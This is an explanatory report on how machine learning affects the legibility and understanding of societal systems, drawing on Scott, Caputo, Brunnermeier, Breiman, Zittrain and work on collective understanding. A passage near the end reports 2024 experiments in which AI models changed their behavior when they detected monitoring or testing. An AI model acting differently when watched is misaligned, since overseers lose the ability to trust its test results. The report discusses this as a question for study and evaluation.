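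Those farmers could at least read the grades. The summaries inside a neural network may not correspond to any human concept, so people harmed by them may struggle even to describe what is happening. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade compare machine-learning systems with the bureaucracies that Scott studied. Both classify people to manage them, and people may change in response. But a bureaucratic category usually has a name, and people who share it can recognise one another and campaign together, whereas an algorithm may put someone in an unnamed group that exists for a few hours.

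Institutions may still misread society. Farrell and Shalizi stress that statistical models gain accuracy in common situations by performing worse in rare ones, sometimes without any signal that a case is unusual. People also change their behavior when they are watched. In Maoist China, inflated harvest figures led the central government to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved. If today's leaders used a language model to assess their subordinates' reports, the subordinates would have a strong incentive to tailor those reports to the model. Dictatorships also suppress open dissent, which destroys the data they would need to predict unrest.

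Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. If so, the benefits agency may gain less insight than its nine-in-ten figure suggests, especially into people with irregular lives, but claimants would still lose their ability to see how the agency works.

### AI as a way to read government

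The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo expects that AI could do the opposite. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* uses "scrutability" for roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. Caputo divides it into two questions, whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and whether they can tell who is responsible for it.

He blames the growing opacity of American government on the time and expertise it takes to understand what agencies do. Judges can't assess a model of how soot disperses, so they mostly check whether an agency followed the right procedure and gave its reasons. Agencies respond by compiling records that will survive a lawsuit, and these records become too long to read. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent three years changing one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It dealt with 700,000 public comments and published a 200-page preamble.

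AI could make such records much easier to read. Caputo imagines a chatbot that explains a proposed rule to the people it affects and cites the underlying documents. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on and how different assumptions would change it. A disabled person whose claim fails would receive a letter listing the missing evidence instead of standard text. He also thinks judges could correct a central model more easily than a large workforce, because a repair to the model affects every case it handles, while overturning one official's biased decision does little about the next one.

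Caputo's proposal would keep the complexity but move it into systems that specialists can audit. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, with its purpose, data, test results and changes, and courts would treat the technical side of a decision as reasonable if the system had passed a proper audit. The public would get short answers to its questions, but would have to rely largely on auditors to check that the answers were true. Caputo expects the greatest gains in routine decisions such as benefit claims. For choices between competing values, such as how to weigh drug safety against patients' access, he thinks AI should only clarify the options.

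Caputo warns that an agency that controls the chatbot could use it as propaganda, by stressing a rule's benefits and playing down its drawbacks. Interest groups could flood consultations with machine-written comments, and wealthy ones could afford better tools than everyone else. An explanation might cite factors that had no influence on the decision. Officials might approve whatever the system recommends, vendors might gain power over the agencies that depend on them, and politicians might pass off a political choice as a technical result. He suggests safeguards, including independent checks on samples of explanations and monitoring of how often officials overrule the system, but says they will miss some failures.

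Caputo disagrees most directly with Farrell and Shalizi over his plan for public comments. He would have AI group the 700,000 comments by the issues they raise so that the agency could answer each group. Farrell and Shalizi draw on work by the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that language models are good at finding broad patterns in comments but poor at spotting rare and unexpected ones. Those comments are often the useful ones because they tell officials something new. If Berliner is right, the agency would repeat the foresters' mistake when it grouped the comments, and a neat summary of public opinion would make the mistake harder to notice.

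Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could take an old consultation, add fifty valid but unusual objections, and compare how many an AI system and a team of human readers each flag for the agency. For benefit decisions, an agency could randomly assign claimants to receive the standard letter or an AI explanation. The explanation works if claimants can then predict how a change in their circumstances would change the result, and if appeals rise among people whom the agency wrongly refused but not among the rest. To test for propaganda, researchers could give congressional staff a record with known errors and see whether those who use the agency's own chatbot find fewer errors than those who use an independent one. Such trials could run in many places. The federal inventory that Caputo cites lists 3,611 uses of AI that US agencies reported for 2025, 445 of which they classed as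 high-impact.

It would take much longer to find out whether agencies write more complicated rules once rules become easy to read. Caputo's account of earlier technologies gives some reason to expect this, since governments largely used the capacity those technologies created to become more complex. A government may also become easier to read without behaving any differently. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared official records on schools and health clinics to see how well states can read their own institutions. His preliminary answer was that "not much" happens when a school or clinic becomes legible.

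## Knowing how to run a system and knowing why it works

Last month's benefit payment is usually a good guess for next month's if nothing changes, but predicting how a change in circumstances would alter the payment is much harder. The same gap exists in other societal systems. On an electricity grid, a forecaster can predict tomorrow's demand from the weather and the day of the week. A control-room engineer can operate the grid, keeping it in balance even when the forecast is wrong. A planner may know what would happen if the country closed its largest plant. People can be good at one of these and poor at the others. The forecaster probably couldn't run the control room, and an engineer with thirty years of experience may have little idea how the grid would behave if batteries replaced half the plants.

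In this report, knowing-how means being able to predict or operate a system successfully. Knowing-why means understanding its causes well enough to say what would happen if the system or its surroundings changed.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated knowing-how as a topic of its own in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first considering the right rule and then applying it. Considering a rule, he argued, is itself something people do well or badly, so if doing it well required considering a further rule, nobody could ever begin. A boy can learn chess by watching and playing, and make only legal moves, without being able to state the rules. Ryle was writing about people, so applying "knowing-how" to a forecasting program stretches the term. But his main point, that running something successfully doesn't prove anyone can explain it, still applies.

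James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the usual starting point for knowing-why. It defines an explanation as something that lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the air pressure is part of the explanation and the needle isn't. Woodward calls a change like pushing the needle an intervention, which roughly means setting one thing from outside and letting everything that depends on it respond. A relationship explains an outcome if it continues to hold under at least some interventions, so knowing-why is a matter of degree.

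### A definition of understanding

A more exact definition comes from an economist. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, defines understanding relative to a question. The question has three parts: the quantity $a$ that somebody wants to know, the class $\mathcal{I}$ of interventions and changes of regime under which the answer must stay valid, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ within which two answers count as the same. Let $M$ be someone's model of the system, and let $M'$ be a refinement, a version of $M$ with more correct detail about what lies underneath. Then $M$ amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement $M'$ and every intervention $i$ in $\mathcal{I}$,

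$$\|a(M,i) - a(M',i)\| \le \varepsilon$$

In words, no further true detail would change the answer by more than the tolerance.

The benefit from the earlier examples pays 400 a month minus half of any earnings above 200. If 100,000 people claim it and each earns 500, each receives 250 and the monthly bill is 25 million. The ministry's model, which applies the rule to the list of claimants, has matched the bill for years. As long as the rule and people's earnings stay the same, extra detail about the claimants makes no difference.

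Now the legislature cuts the reduction from 50 cents to 40. Under the ministry's model, each payment is 280 and the bill is 28 million. One refinement includes the 20,000 people who earn about 1,100 and now qualify for 40 a month each, which raises the bill to 28.8 million. If the ministry needs an answer to within 1 million, its model is still good enough. A second refinement accounts for existing claimants working longer hours in response, until they earn 550. Their payments fall to 260 and the total bill to 26.8 million. The ministry's figure is now 1.2 million too high, so by this definition the ministry did not understand what the reform would cost.

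The ministry could have done so without knowing everything about its claimants. Brunnermeier says that understanding how people behave in the aggregate doesn't require a model of every neuron in eight billion brains. He compares his definition to effective theories in physics, which leave out detail that doesn't affect the quantities of interest. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, for example, without following each molecule.

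Years of correct forecasts are not enough either, because the class of interventions can include changes that nobody has made yet. Brunnermeier reads Woodward as asking for correct answers to what-if questions, and he asks for more than that. This extra demand seems to matter when errors cancel out. If the new claimants had added 2 million and the longer hours had saved 2 million, the ministry's 28 million would have been exactly right, but only by luck. Adding either fact alone to the model would have moved its answer by twice the tolerance, so the model would still fail, provided that a refinement with only one of the two facts counts as correct.

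A single correct refinement that moves the answer too far is enough to refute the ministry's claim to understand the benefit. The ministry can never confirm the claim, because it would have to check every correct refinement, including the ones nobody has thought of. Brunnermeier calls the criterion "falsifiable rather than certifiable". A regulator that accepted this definition couldn't sensibly ask a bank to prove that it understands its trading system, but it could ask which refinements and interventions the bank had tried.

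The definition applies to machines as well as people, and Brunnermeier uses it to begin an account of how human and AI understanding may diverge. He holds that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, understood the game more deeply than Lee did. One of its moves looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be strong. He may well be right about understanding which move is best under the standard rules. But the whole match was played under those rules, so it is weak evidence about how AlphaGo would have coped with a larger board or a different way of scoring.

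### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

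Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than average, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk of dying would have been much higher than other people's.

Invented numbers show why the model predicts well but still misleads. Suppose 11 percent of all pneumonia patients die, but only 6 percent of asthmatics do, because doctors send them to intensive care. At home, 30 percent of them would die. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 6 percent risk for asthmatics. As long as doctors keep sending them to intensive care, that prediction is correct, and next year's records will confirm it. Then the hospital starts using the model and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 percent, including the asthmatics, 30 percent of whom die. The prediction was correct only while asthmatics received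 intensive care, and the hospital stopped that care because of the prediction.

Whether this model is good depends on who uses it. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they actually get, whereas a doctor choosing that care wants to know what would happen without it.

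More records of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because hardly any of them would describe an asthmatic treated at home. The project could have learned how such patients fare by sending some asthmatics home at random, but as Caruana and colleagues note, such an experiment is usually unethical. Somebody had to know enough about hospitals to see what caused the pattern.

The researchers rejected the neural networks, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma error, because they were worried about errors they hadn't found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then wrongly predict that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose a simpler statistical method, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form they could see and change.

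The 2015 paper presents a model that avoids much of this trade-off. It gives each patient a risk score by adding up a separate contribution from each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, plus a few contributions from pairs of features. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph. On data from 14,199 patients, the model was slightly more accurate than the four alternatives it was compared with. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gives the higher score to the one who died about 86 percent of the time. The model also reproduced the asthma pattern and showed two similar patterns that the earlier project had missed, for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain.

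The doctors could read the model but couldn't learn the causes from it. The predicted risk jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that many patients had retired at about 65, and that retirement may have changed their activity, their insurance or how soon they saw a doctor. They also say that such details could come from overfitting, in which a model picks up random features of its data. The graph would look the same whether the cause was insurance, in which case earlier or better coverage might save lives, or overfitting, in which case changing the coverage would do nothing. Correcting how the model handles asthma also requires outside knowledge. Deleting the asthma term stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the records contain little evidence about how much risk to add instead.

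### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The hospital records lacked the cases that would have revealed the cause. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model whose training data had no such gap, because one simple law had generated all of it. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

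The history of astronomy suggested what to test next. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

and the same law applies to moons, comets and falling objects. Anyone who has grasped this law should need only a few examples to work out the force on a planet at other points in its orbit. So Vafa and colleagues gave their trained model 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, trained it a little further on these, and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor.

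They repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used software that searches for the formula that best fits a model's predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include the distance between planet and sun. To check that the task was feasible, the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true positions, velocities and masses along with the same examples of forces. The software recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

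The researchers concluded that the transformer relied on a collection of shortcuts, each good for part of its task. Models they trained on the board game Othello failed in a similar way. When they had such a model reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The model had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict a legal move.

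Knowing Newton's law of gravity lets us predict how the planets would move if the solar system changed. A planet on a circular orbit moves at speed $\sqrt{GM/r}$, where $M$ is the sun's mass, and it would escape at speed $\sqrt{2GM/r}$. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the escape speed would fall to the planet's current speed, so the planet would leave and never return. We can work this out from the law although nobody has ever seen it happen, whereas a method that only extends the curve of past positions would predict another orbit.

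Vafa and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about neural networks in general than it first appears. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how positions were encoded. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring points were no more alike than those for distant ones. The model never fully learned which points were close together, which made it hard to learn a force that depends on distance.

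Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the task, added noise during training so that errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the model could use. They could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the model's internal activity when it used 100 positions, and the gravitational force almost perfectly instead when it used only two. They called the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

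The Keplerian model made better predictions because a curve through many points is less affected by noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone who chose between the models by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented force less precisely. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because under Newton's laws two successive positions are enough to determine the next, and they searched the model for a quantity they could already calculate. Nobody has a comparable law for the bond market to guide such a search. Liu and colleagues also speculate, plausibly, that a Newtonian model would perform better in radically unfamiliar conditions.

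### When people respond to a policy

People, unlike planets, change their behavior in response to forecasts and changes in the law. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this made the large statistical models of his day useless for comparing policies, even if they forecast well. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique.

The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms earn, and they hire more people. Let unemployment $u$, in percent, depend on inflation $\pi$ and expected inflation $\pi^e$ as follows:

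$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For many years the central bank aims at 2 percent inflation and people expect 2 percent, although the actual figure varies. A statistician finds that unemployment over those years follows $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, where $\pi$ is inflation. When inflation is 4 percent, unemployment is 4 percent, and when inflation is zero, unemployment is 6 percent. The formula forecasts well, and it suggests that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. The government therefore announces a target of 6 percent. People come to expect 6 percent and agree on wages accordingly, so unemployment goes back to 5 percent, the same as it was at 2 percent inflation, and inflation stays higher.

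The statistician described the past correctly. But the number 6 in the formula depended on people's expectations, and the new policy changed them. This is partly why Brunnermeier included the class of interventions in his definition. A model may forecast well enough within one policy regime but fail to predict what happens when the regime changes.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy would not change. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a blog post on economics, lists these as people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. The post describes the critique as an important insight, but applies it to the New Classical models that Lucas's own school went on to build. Knowing that a forecast may break down when policy changes does not tell economists which relationships will hold.

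The size of the effect also varies. A small change in a tax that few people notice may barely change behavior, and the old statistical relationship will then still predict the outcome within any reasonable margin of error. Lucas showed that a government can't tell from a good forecasting record whether its own policy change is such a case.

### Intellectual debt

The drug modafinil keeps people awake, but its package insert stated that the mechanism is unknown. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses modafinil to introduce the debt that a society takes on when it gets answers first and explanations later, if at all. Drug research has long worked this way, and aspirin went unexplained for about a century. Zittrain, a law scholar, argues that machine learning extends the practice to almost every other field.

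He thinks some of this debt is acceptable. Refusing a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works would be pedantic, and nobody needs a theory of why an AI system's pizza recipe tastes good. But he worries about the total amount of debt, and gives three reasons.

People who don't know why a system works can't easily tell when it will stop working. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with full confidence. They also painted a plastic turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. Someone who wants to cheat a system can search for such cases, so a good record on ordinary cases is little protection.

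The second problem is that systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two sellers on Amazon were offering a book about flies for 1.7 and 2.1 million dollars. From the daily price changes, he worked out that one seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.27059 times the first one's. Each full round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. Each rule would have been sensible if the other seller had set prices by hand. Eisen could find the fault with a little arithmetic because both rules were simple, but they wouldn't have been if each seller had used a large machine-learning model to set prices.

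Drugs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ten drugs form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Pharmacologists who know that the same enzyme breaks down two drugs can guess that the pair may be dangerous. Without such knowledge, they have to test every pair or, as Zittrain says happens in practice, wait until patients come to harm.

His third worry is about science. Companies hold much of the best data and may be satisfied with answers that work. If funding and prestige also move towards prediction, fewer researchers will look for explanations. The debt would then grow where the people most interested in finding the missing explanations can't see it.

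Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Data and algorithms that enough people depend on would be held in escrow for academics to study. This would at least show researchers where to start. But the comparison with financial debt is imperfect, because a borrower knows how much she owes, while the harm from not knowing why a system works depends on which changes are coming. A benefits agency whose rules never change might never suffer any. The balance sheet could therefore list the debts but would struggle to estimate their size.

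### When prediction is enough

The statistician Leo Breiman would have thought much of this concern misplaced. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he complained that most of his colleagues assumed a simple formula for how nature produces the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature. He argued that these were really conclusions about the formula, and could be wrong if the formula imitated nature badly. He wanted statisticians to treat the mechanism as unknown and to judge methods by how well they predict new data. He also pointed out that very different formulas often fit about equally well. There are more than 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and several of the best choices may be almost tied while suggesting different causes.

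Breiman argues well against much of what people accept as knowing why a system works. An official with a neat but false theory of unemployment may well do more harm than one with an accurate forecast and no theory.

Milton Friedman defended a similar position for economics in 1953. A theory that assumes an expert billiards player can solve the equations of motion will predict his shots well, even though he can't solve them. Friedman thought economists should judge their own theories by how well they predict, too. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism because it treats theories as instruments for prediction and not as descriptions of hidden causes.

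An instrumentalist can also answer the pneumonia case, because what-if questions are predictions. If hospitals had sent patients home at random, a neural network trained on the results would have predicted quite well what happens to asthmatics at home, without anyone having to explain why. On this view, the 1990s models lacked the right data rather than knowledge of causes. That is correct, and it is also why a drug agency can responsibly approve a medicine like modafinil, since a clinical trial tests the same intervention that doctors will later carry out.

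But overseers of societal systems often have no such experimental data. A country can't repeatedly close its largest power plant at random times to measure the effect, and few governments could try out an inflation target on some citizens and not on others. When nobody has tried a change before, overseers need some reason to believe that past relationships will still hold after it, and accurate predictions under the old conditions don't give them one.

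Prediction alone is enough when conditions stay close to those in the data and nobody uses the prediction to change whatever produces the outcome. Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand usually meets both conditions, and operators find out within a day if the forecast is wrong. But if the country introduces cheap electricity at night, a million car owners may start charging at midnight, and the relationship between temperature and demand that the forecast relies on would no longer hold. Knowing in advance which changes will matter takes some knowledge of causes. Zittrain compares people who trust a system for its record to a chicken that expects the farmer to keep bringing feed because he always has.

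Instrumentalism suits users and operators better than overseers, because users and operators mostly ask about the system as it is, whereas overseers often have to ask what would happen if it changed. A ministry could replace its analysts with an accurate forecasting model and pay every claimant correctly for ten years. It might realize that it could no longer predict the effects of a change only when the legislature asked what a reform would cost.

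## Individual and collective understanding

No single person understands a modern economy or an electricity grid. Even a ministry's estimate of what a benefit reform would cost draws on a lawyer who knows the rule, an economist who knows how people respond to it, and a clerk who knows which records are unreliable. If understanding a system means that one person understands all of it, then people stopped understanding large societal systems long ago, and AI can't take that understanding away. The worry that AI could reduce our understanding of these systems makes sense only if a group can understand something that none of its members understands alone.

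### How well people judge their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people know how well they understand everyday devices, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

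The second ratings were lower. Later researchers used data from two of the original studies to calculate a drop of 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread between people's ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell little or not at all when people had to state facts, retell the plot of a film or describe a procedure such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence.

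In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson discusses whether regression to the mean could explain the drop in ratings. It doesn't easily explain why the average fell. People whose first ratings are unusually high or low by chance will tend to give second ratings closer to the average, but this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones. When Wilson repeated the exercise with the same people a week later, their ratings fell again, by more than the first time.

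A popular hypothesis is that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others know. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. In one experiment that Wilson describes, people claimed to understand invented phenomena better when they heard that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could strengthen this effect, since people may feel that they already know whatever a machine can tell them. People may also answer an easier question than the one researchers ask. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they may confuse being able to operate a device (knowing-how) with knowing how its parts produce its behavior (knowing-why).

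Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) extended the experiment to public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a higher retirement age, and had each person explain how two of them work. Average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Political positions also moved slightly towards the middle. Among the 87 people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest view). Some of them might have felt obliged to sound less certain after a poor explanation, so the other 111 stated their positions only afterwards, and their average extremity was 1.19.

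In a second experiment, with 112 people, those who listed reasons for their views instead of explaining how the policy works did not become more moderate. In a third, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those who began with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had tried to explain the policy.

The political result has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one other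 replication, which also failed. In that replication, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that positions were more extreme when people spelled out their understanding. Trying to explain a policy seems to show people how little they understand, but it probably doesn't make them more moderate.

The finding that did hold up matters for measuring legibility. A government that asked citizens whether they understood the benefit system would mostly learn how confident they feel. It would learn more about their understanding by giving them a payslip and asking them to work out the benefit payment.

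### Relying on what other people know

Someone who can't explain how a zipper works can usually find a person who knows. Keil (2003) argued in *Folkscience* that people manage in a complicated world with a rough understanding of how things work and an ability to judge and use what others know.

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose a patient believes a medicine is safe because her doctor says so, and the doctor's evidence is a set of trials that the patient couldn't assess. Hardwig thought she could still have a good reason for her belief if she had good reason to believe that her doctor has good reasons. On a strict view of rationality, her belief is unjustified because she doesn't have the evidence herself. But if she insisted on judging the trials, she would probably judge them badly, so it is more rational for her to defer.

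Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors. The work took more years of labour than one person has in a career, and no author had all the skills it needed. According to Hardwig, either each physicist knows the result without having most of the evidence, or only the group knows it.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a US Navy ship, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins showed how such a group works in practice. Near the coast, sailors on each side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks, another sailor timed and recorded the measurements, and a fourth drew a line on the chart for each one. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The sailor with the chart could find this position without seeing the landmarks, and the sailors who sighted them didn't need to know it. The chart also exposed errors, because three accurate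 lines meet almost at a point, whereas a wrong measurement produces a large triangle.

On one approach to harbour, the ship lost power and its main compass failed. For each landmark, the crew had to add several corrections to a reading from a magnetic compass. At first they did the sums inconsistently. After a few dozen attempts, they had settled into dividing the arithmetic efficiently, in a way no one had designed. According to Hutchins, the team was using this solution before any member had noticed it.

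Philosophers disagree about whether a group like this understands anything. Many describe understanding as grasping how things fit together, and grasping seems to require a mind. If so, the crew is just people who each understand something and a procedure that combines what they do. Others point out that a group can answer questions, explain its answers and correct its mistakes, which is most of what we look for when judging whether a person understands. Alexander Bird went further in *Social Knowing* (2010), imagining a scientist who publishes a discovery that everyone later forgets. Bird held that science still knows the result, because a researcher who needs it can look it up. Jennifer Lackey objected that knowledge nobody has in mind can't guide what a community does.

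Legibility doesn't depend on whether a group can itself understand something. If a minister can get a correct answer by phoning three departments, the system is legible to her for that question. Lackey's objection still matters in practice, because control room operators with two minutes to prevent a blackout can't use a report that everyone has forgotten.

### When a group understands

Brunnermeier defines collective understanding without requiring a group mind. His test for individual understanding is that no further correct detail would change the answer to a question by more than the tolerance. A group understands something, relative to a question, if its members' partial models jointly pass this test and if institutions that each member can justifiably trust bring those models together.

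For trust to be justified, he says, at least one member must understand each part of the combined model, and institutions must make it possible to evaluate how well people perform, detect deviations and impose consequences. A patient who takes an approved medicine relies on a chemist who understands the compound and a statistician who understands the trials, neither of whom she will meet. She can trust them because the agency reviews their work, doctors report side effects, and a company that hides bad results may end up in court.

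It is hard to be sure that someone understands each part of a system. Gaviria and Corredor report that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overestimate their understanding in their work. An organisation that lists one expert for each part may therefore be recording the experts' confidence rather than their understanding. It could instead ask each expert to predict the results of a test before it is run.

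Aspirin illustrates how little a group may need to know to understand something. Companies sold it from 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. No mechanism was known until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. (Zittrain's figure of about a century counts to a later explanation.) Brunnermeier argues that society already understood aspirin before 1971 and that nobody had to know the mechanism, because it didn't change how doctors prescribed the drug. He adds that society could do without the mechanism because aspirin's effects are stable and aspirin does not adapt, plan or fabricate evidence about itself.

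This is convincing for whether aspirin relieves a headache, but society understood other questions about aspirin less well. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before health authorities warned in the 1980s of a link with Reye's syndrome, a rare but often fatal illness. By Brunnermeier's own test, nobody had understood whether aspirin was safe for a child with flu, because a further correct detail changed the answer. Statistics revealed the link without knowledge of the mechanism, so the institutions for detecting deviations did eventually work. Vane's discovery also helped with questions that clinical records could hardly answer, such as why several similar drugs both relieve pain and irritate the stomach.

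### Five experts and a missing interaction

A group can fail the test even when every part of the system has an expert. For example, a hypothetical electricity grid has power plants, transmission lines, rooftop solar panels, a market that pays for spare capacity, and automatic switches that cut off some districts when a plant fails. Each part has one engineer or economist who understands it thoroughly.

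The switches cut off ten districts that use 60 megawatts each. When a 600-megawatt plant fails on a winter evening, the switches remove 600 megawatts of demand and bring the grid back into balance. The expert on the switches has tested them many times and is right about what they do.

On a sunny day at noon, the solar panels in each of these districts produce 80 megawatts. Each district uses 60 and sends the other 20 to the rest of the grid. If the plant fails then, cutting off the ten districts removes 200 megawatts of supply, and the shortage grows from 600 to 800 megawatts. The frequency keeps falling, so the switches cut off ten more districts like these, and the shortage reaches 1,000 megawatts.

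The solar expert knew that the districts exported power at noon, and the switch expert knew which districts the switches would cut off, but nobody put the two facts together. If asked whether the grid would survive the loss of that plant, the five of them would have said yes, and learning a single correct detail would have reversed their answer. As a group, they did not understand the grid with respect to this question, although they would have if it had covered only winter evenings.

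Brunnermeier's condition that somebody must understand each part therefore has to include the interactions between parts. Five parts form ten pairs and 26 combinations of two or more. Most of these probably don't matter, so they don't each need an expert, but somebody should have the job of looking for the ones that matter. Real grid engineers know about this effect of solar power, and they can look for others by simulating the whole grid. In the invented grid, the institutions evaluated each expert's work separately, so all five experts would have received excellent reviews before the blackout.

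### When only an AI holds a part

Suppose the grid company replaces the switches' fixed list with an AI model that decides which districts to cut off. The model trains on millions of simulated failures, including many on sunny days. It would probably learn to spare districts that export power, even if no engineer had noticed the problem. The grid would then be safer than when five people understood its parts. A household that only wants the lights to stay on would have good reason to welcome the change.

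However, the group of experts no longer includes anyone who understands how the grid chooses which districts to cut off. Sometimes they can manage without this understanding, as doctors did with aspirin. If the company leaves the model unchanged after training, engineers can run thousands of simulated failures and find that the model restores the balance within two seconds in all but a few. This rough description may be enough to judge whether the grid would survive the loss of its largest plant.

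The description becomes less reliable if the company retrains the model every month or if battery owners learn to profit from its decisions, because the system will have changed since last year's tests.

Deviations also become harder to detect. If a human operator cuts off a district with two hospitals, a supervisor can ask why and compare the answer with the operator's instructions. If the model does this, the engineers may not be able to tell whether it made a mistake or avoided a worse failure they hadn't foreseen. Rerunning the event in a simulator with a different choice helps only if the simulator includes whatever the model was responding to.

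Tests of more general AI agents may mislead. Brunnermeier cites experiments from 2024 in which AI models changed their behavior when there were signs of monitoring or testing. The researchers designed the conditions to elicit this behavior, so the experiments don't show how common it is in ordinary use. But they do make good test results weaker evidence about an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

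Brunnermeier notes that an organisation is still accountable for an opaque model it builds or uses, so a court could fine the grid company after a blackout. A fine would give the company a strong reason to fix the model but wouldn't help it find the fault.

Brunnermeier reserves societal understanding for what people can draw on through institutions they trust, so the AI does not count as a member of the group even if it understands how to choose the districts. Without this restriction, a group could count as understanding everything in a system that none of its human members could question. But if the AI can explain its choices well enough for an engineer to predict them, then a person also understands that part.

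Mathematics shows the same problem unusually clearly, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Brunnermeier reports that in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described AI as increasingly good at producing and formally verifying proofs, but weak at explaining them and at the slow work of turning results into textbooks and mature theories. Tao called this mismatch "proof indigestion". Brunnermeier concludes that a verified proof that no mathematician can absorb is correct but remains outside collective understanding, because nobody in the community understands that part.

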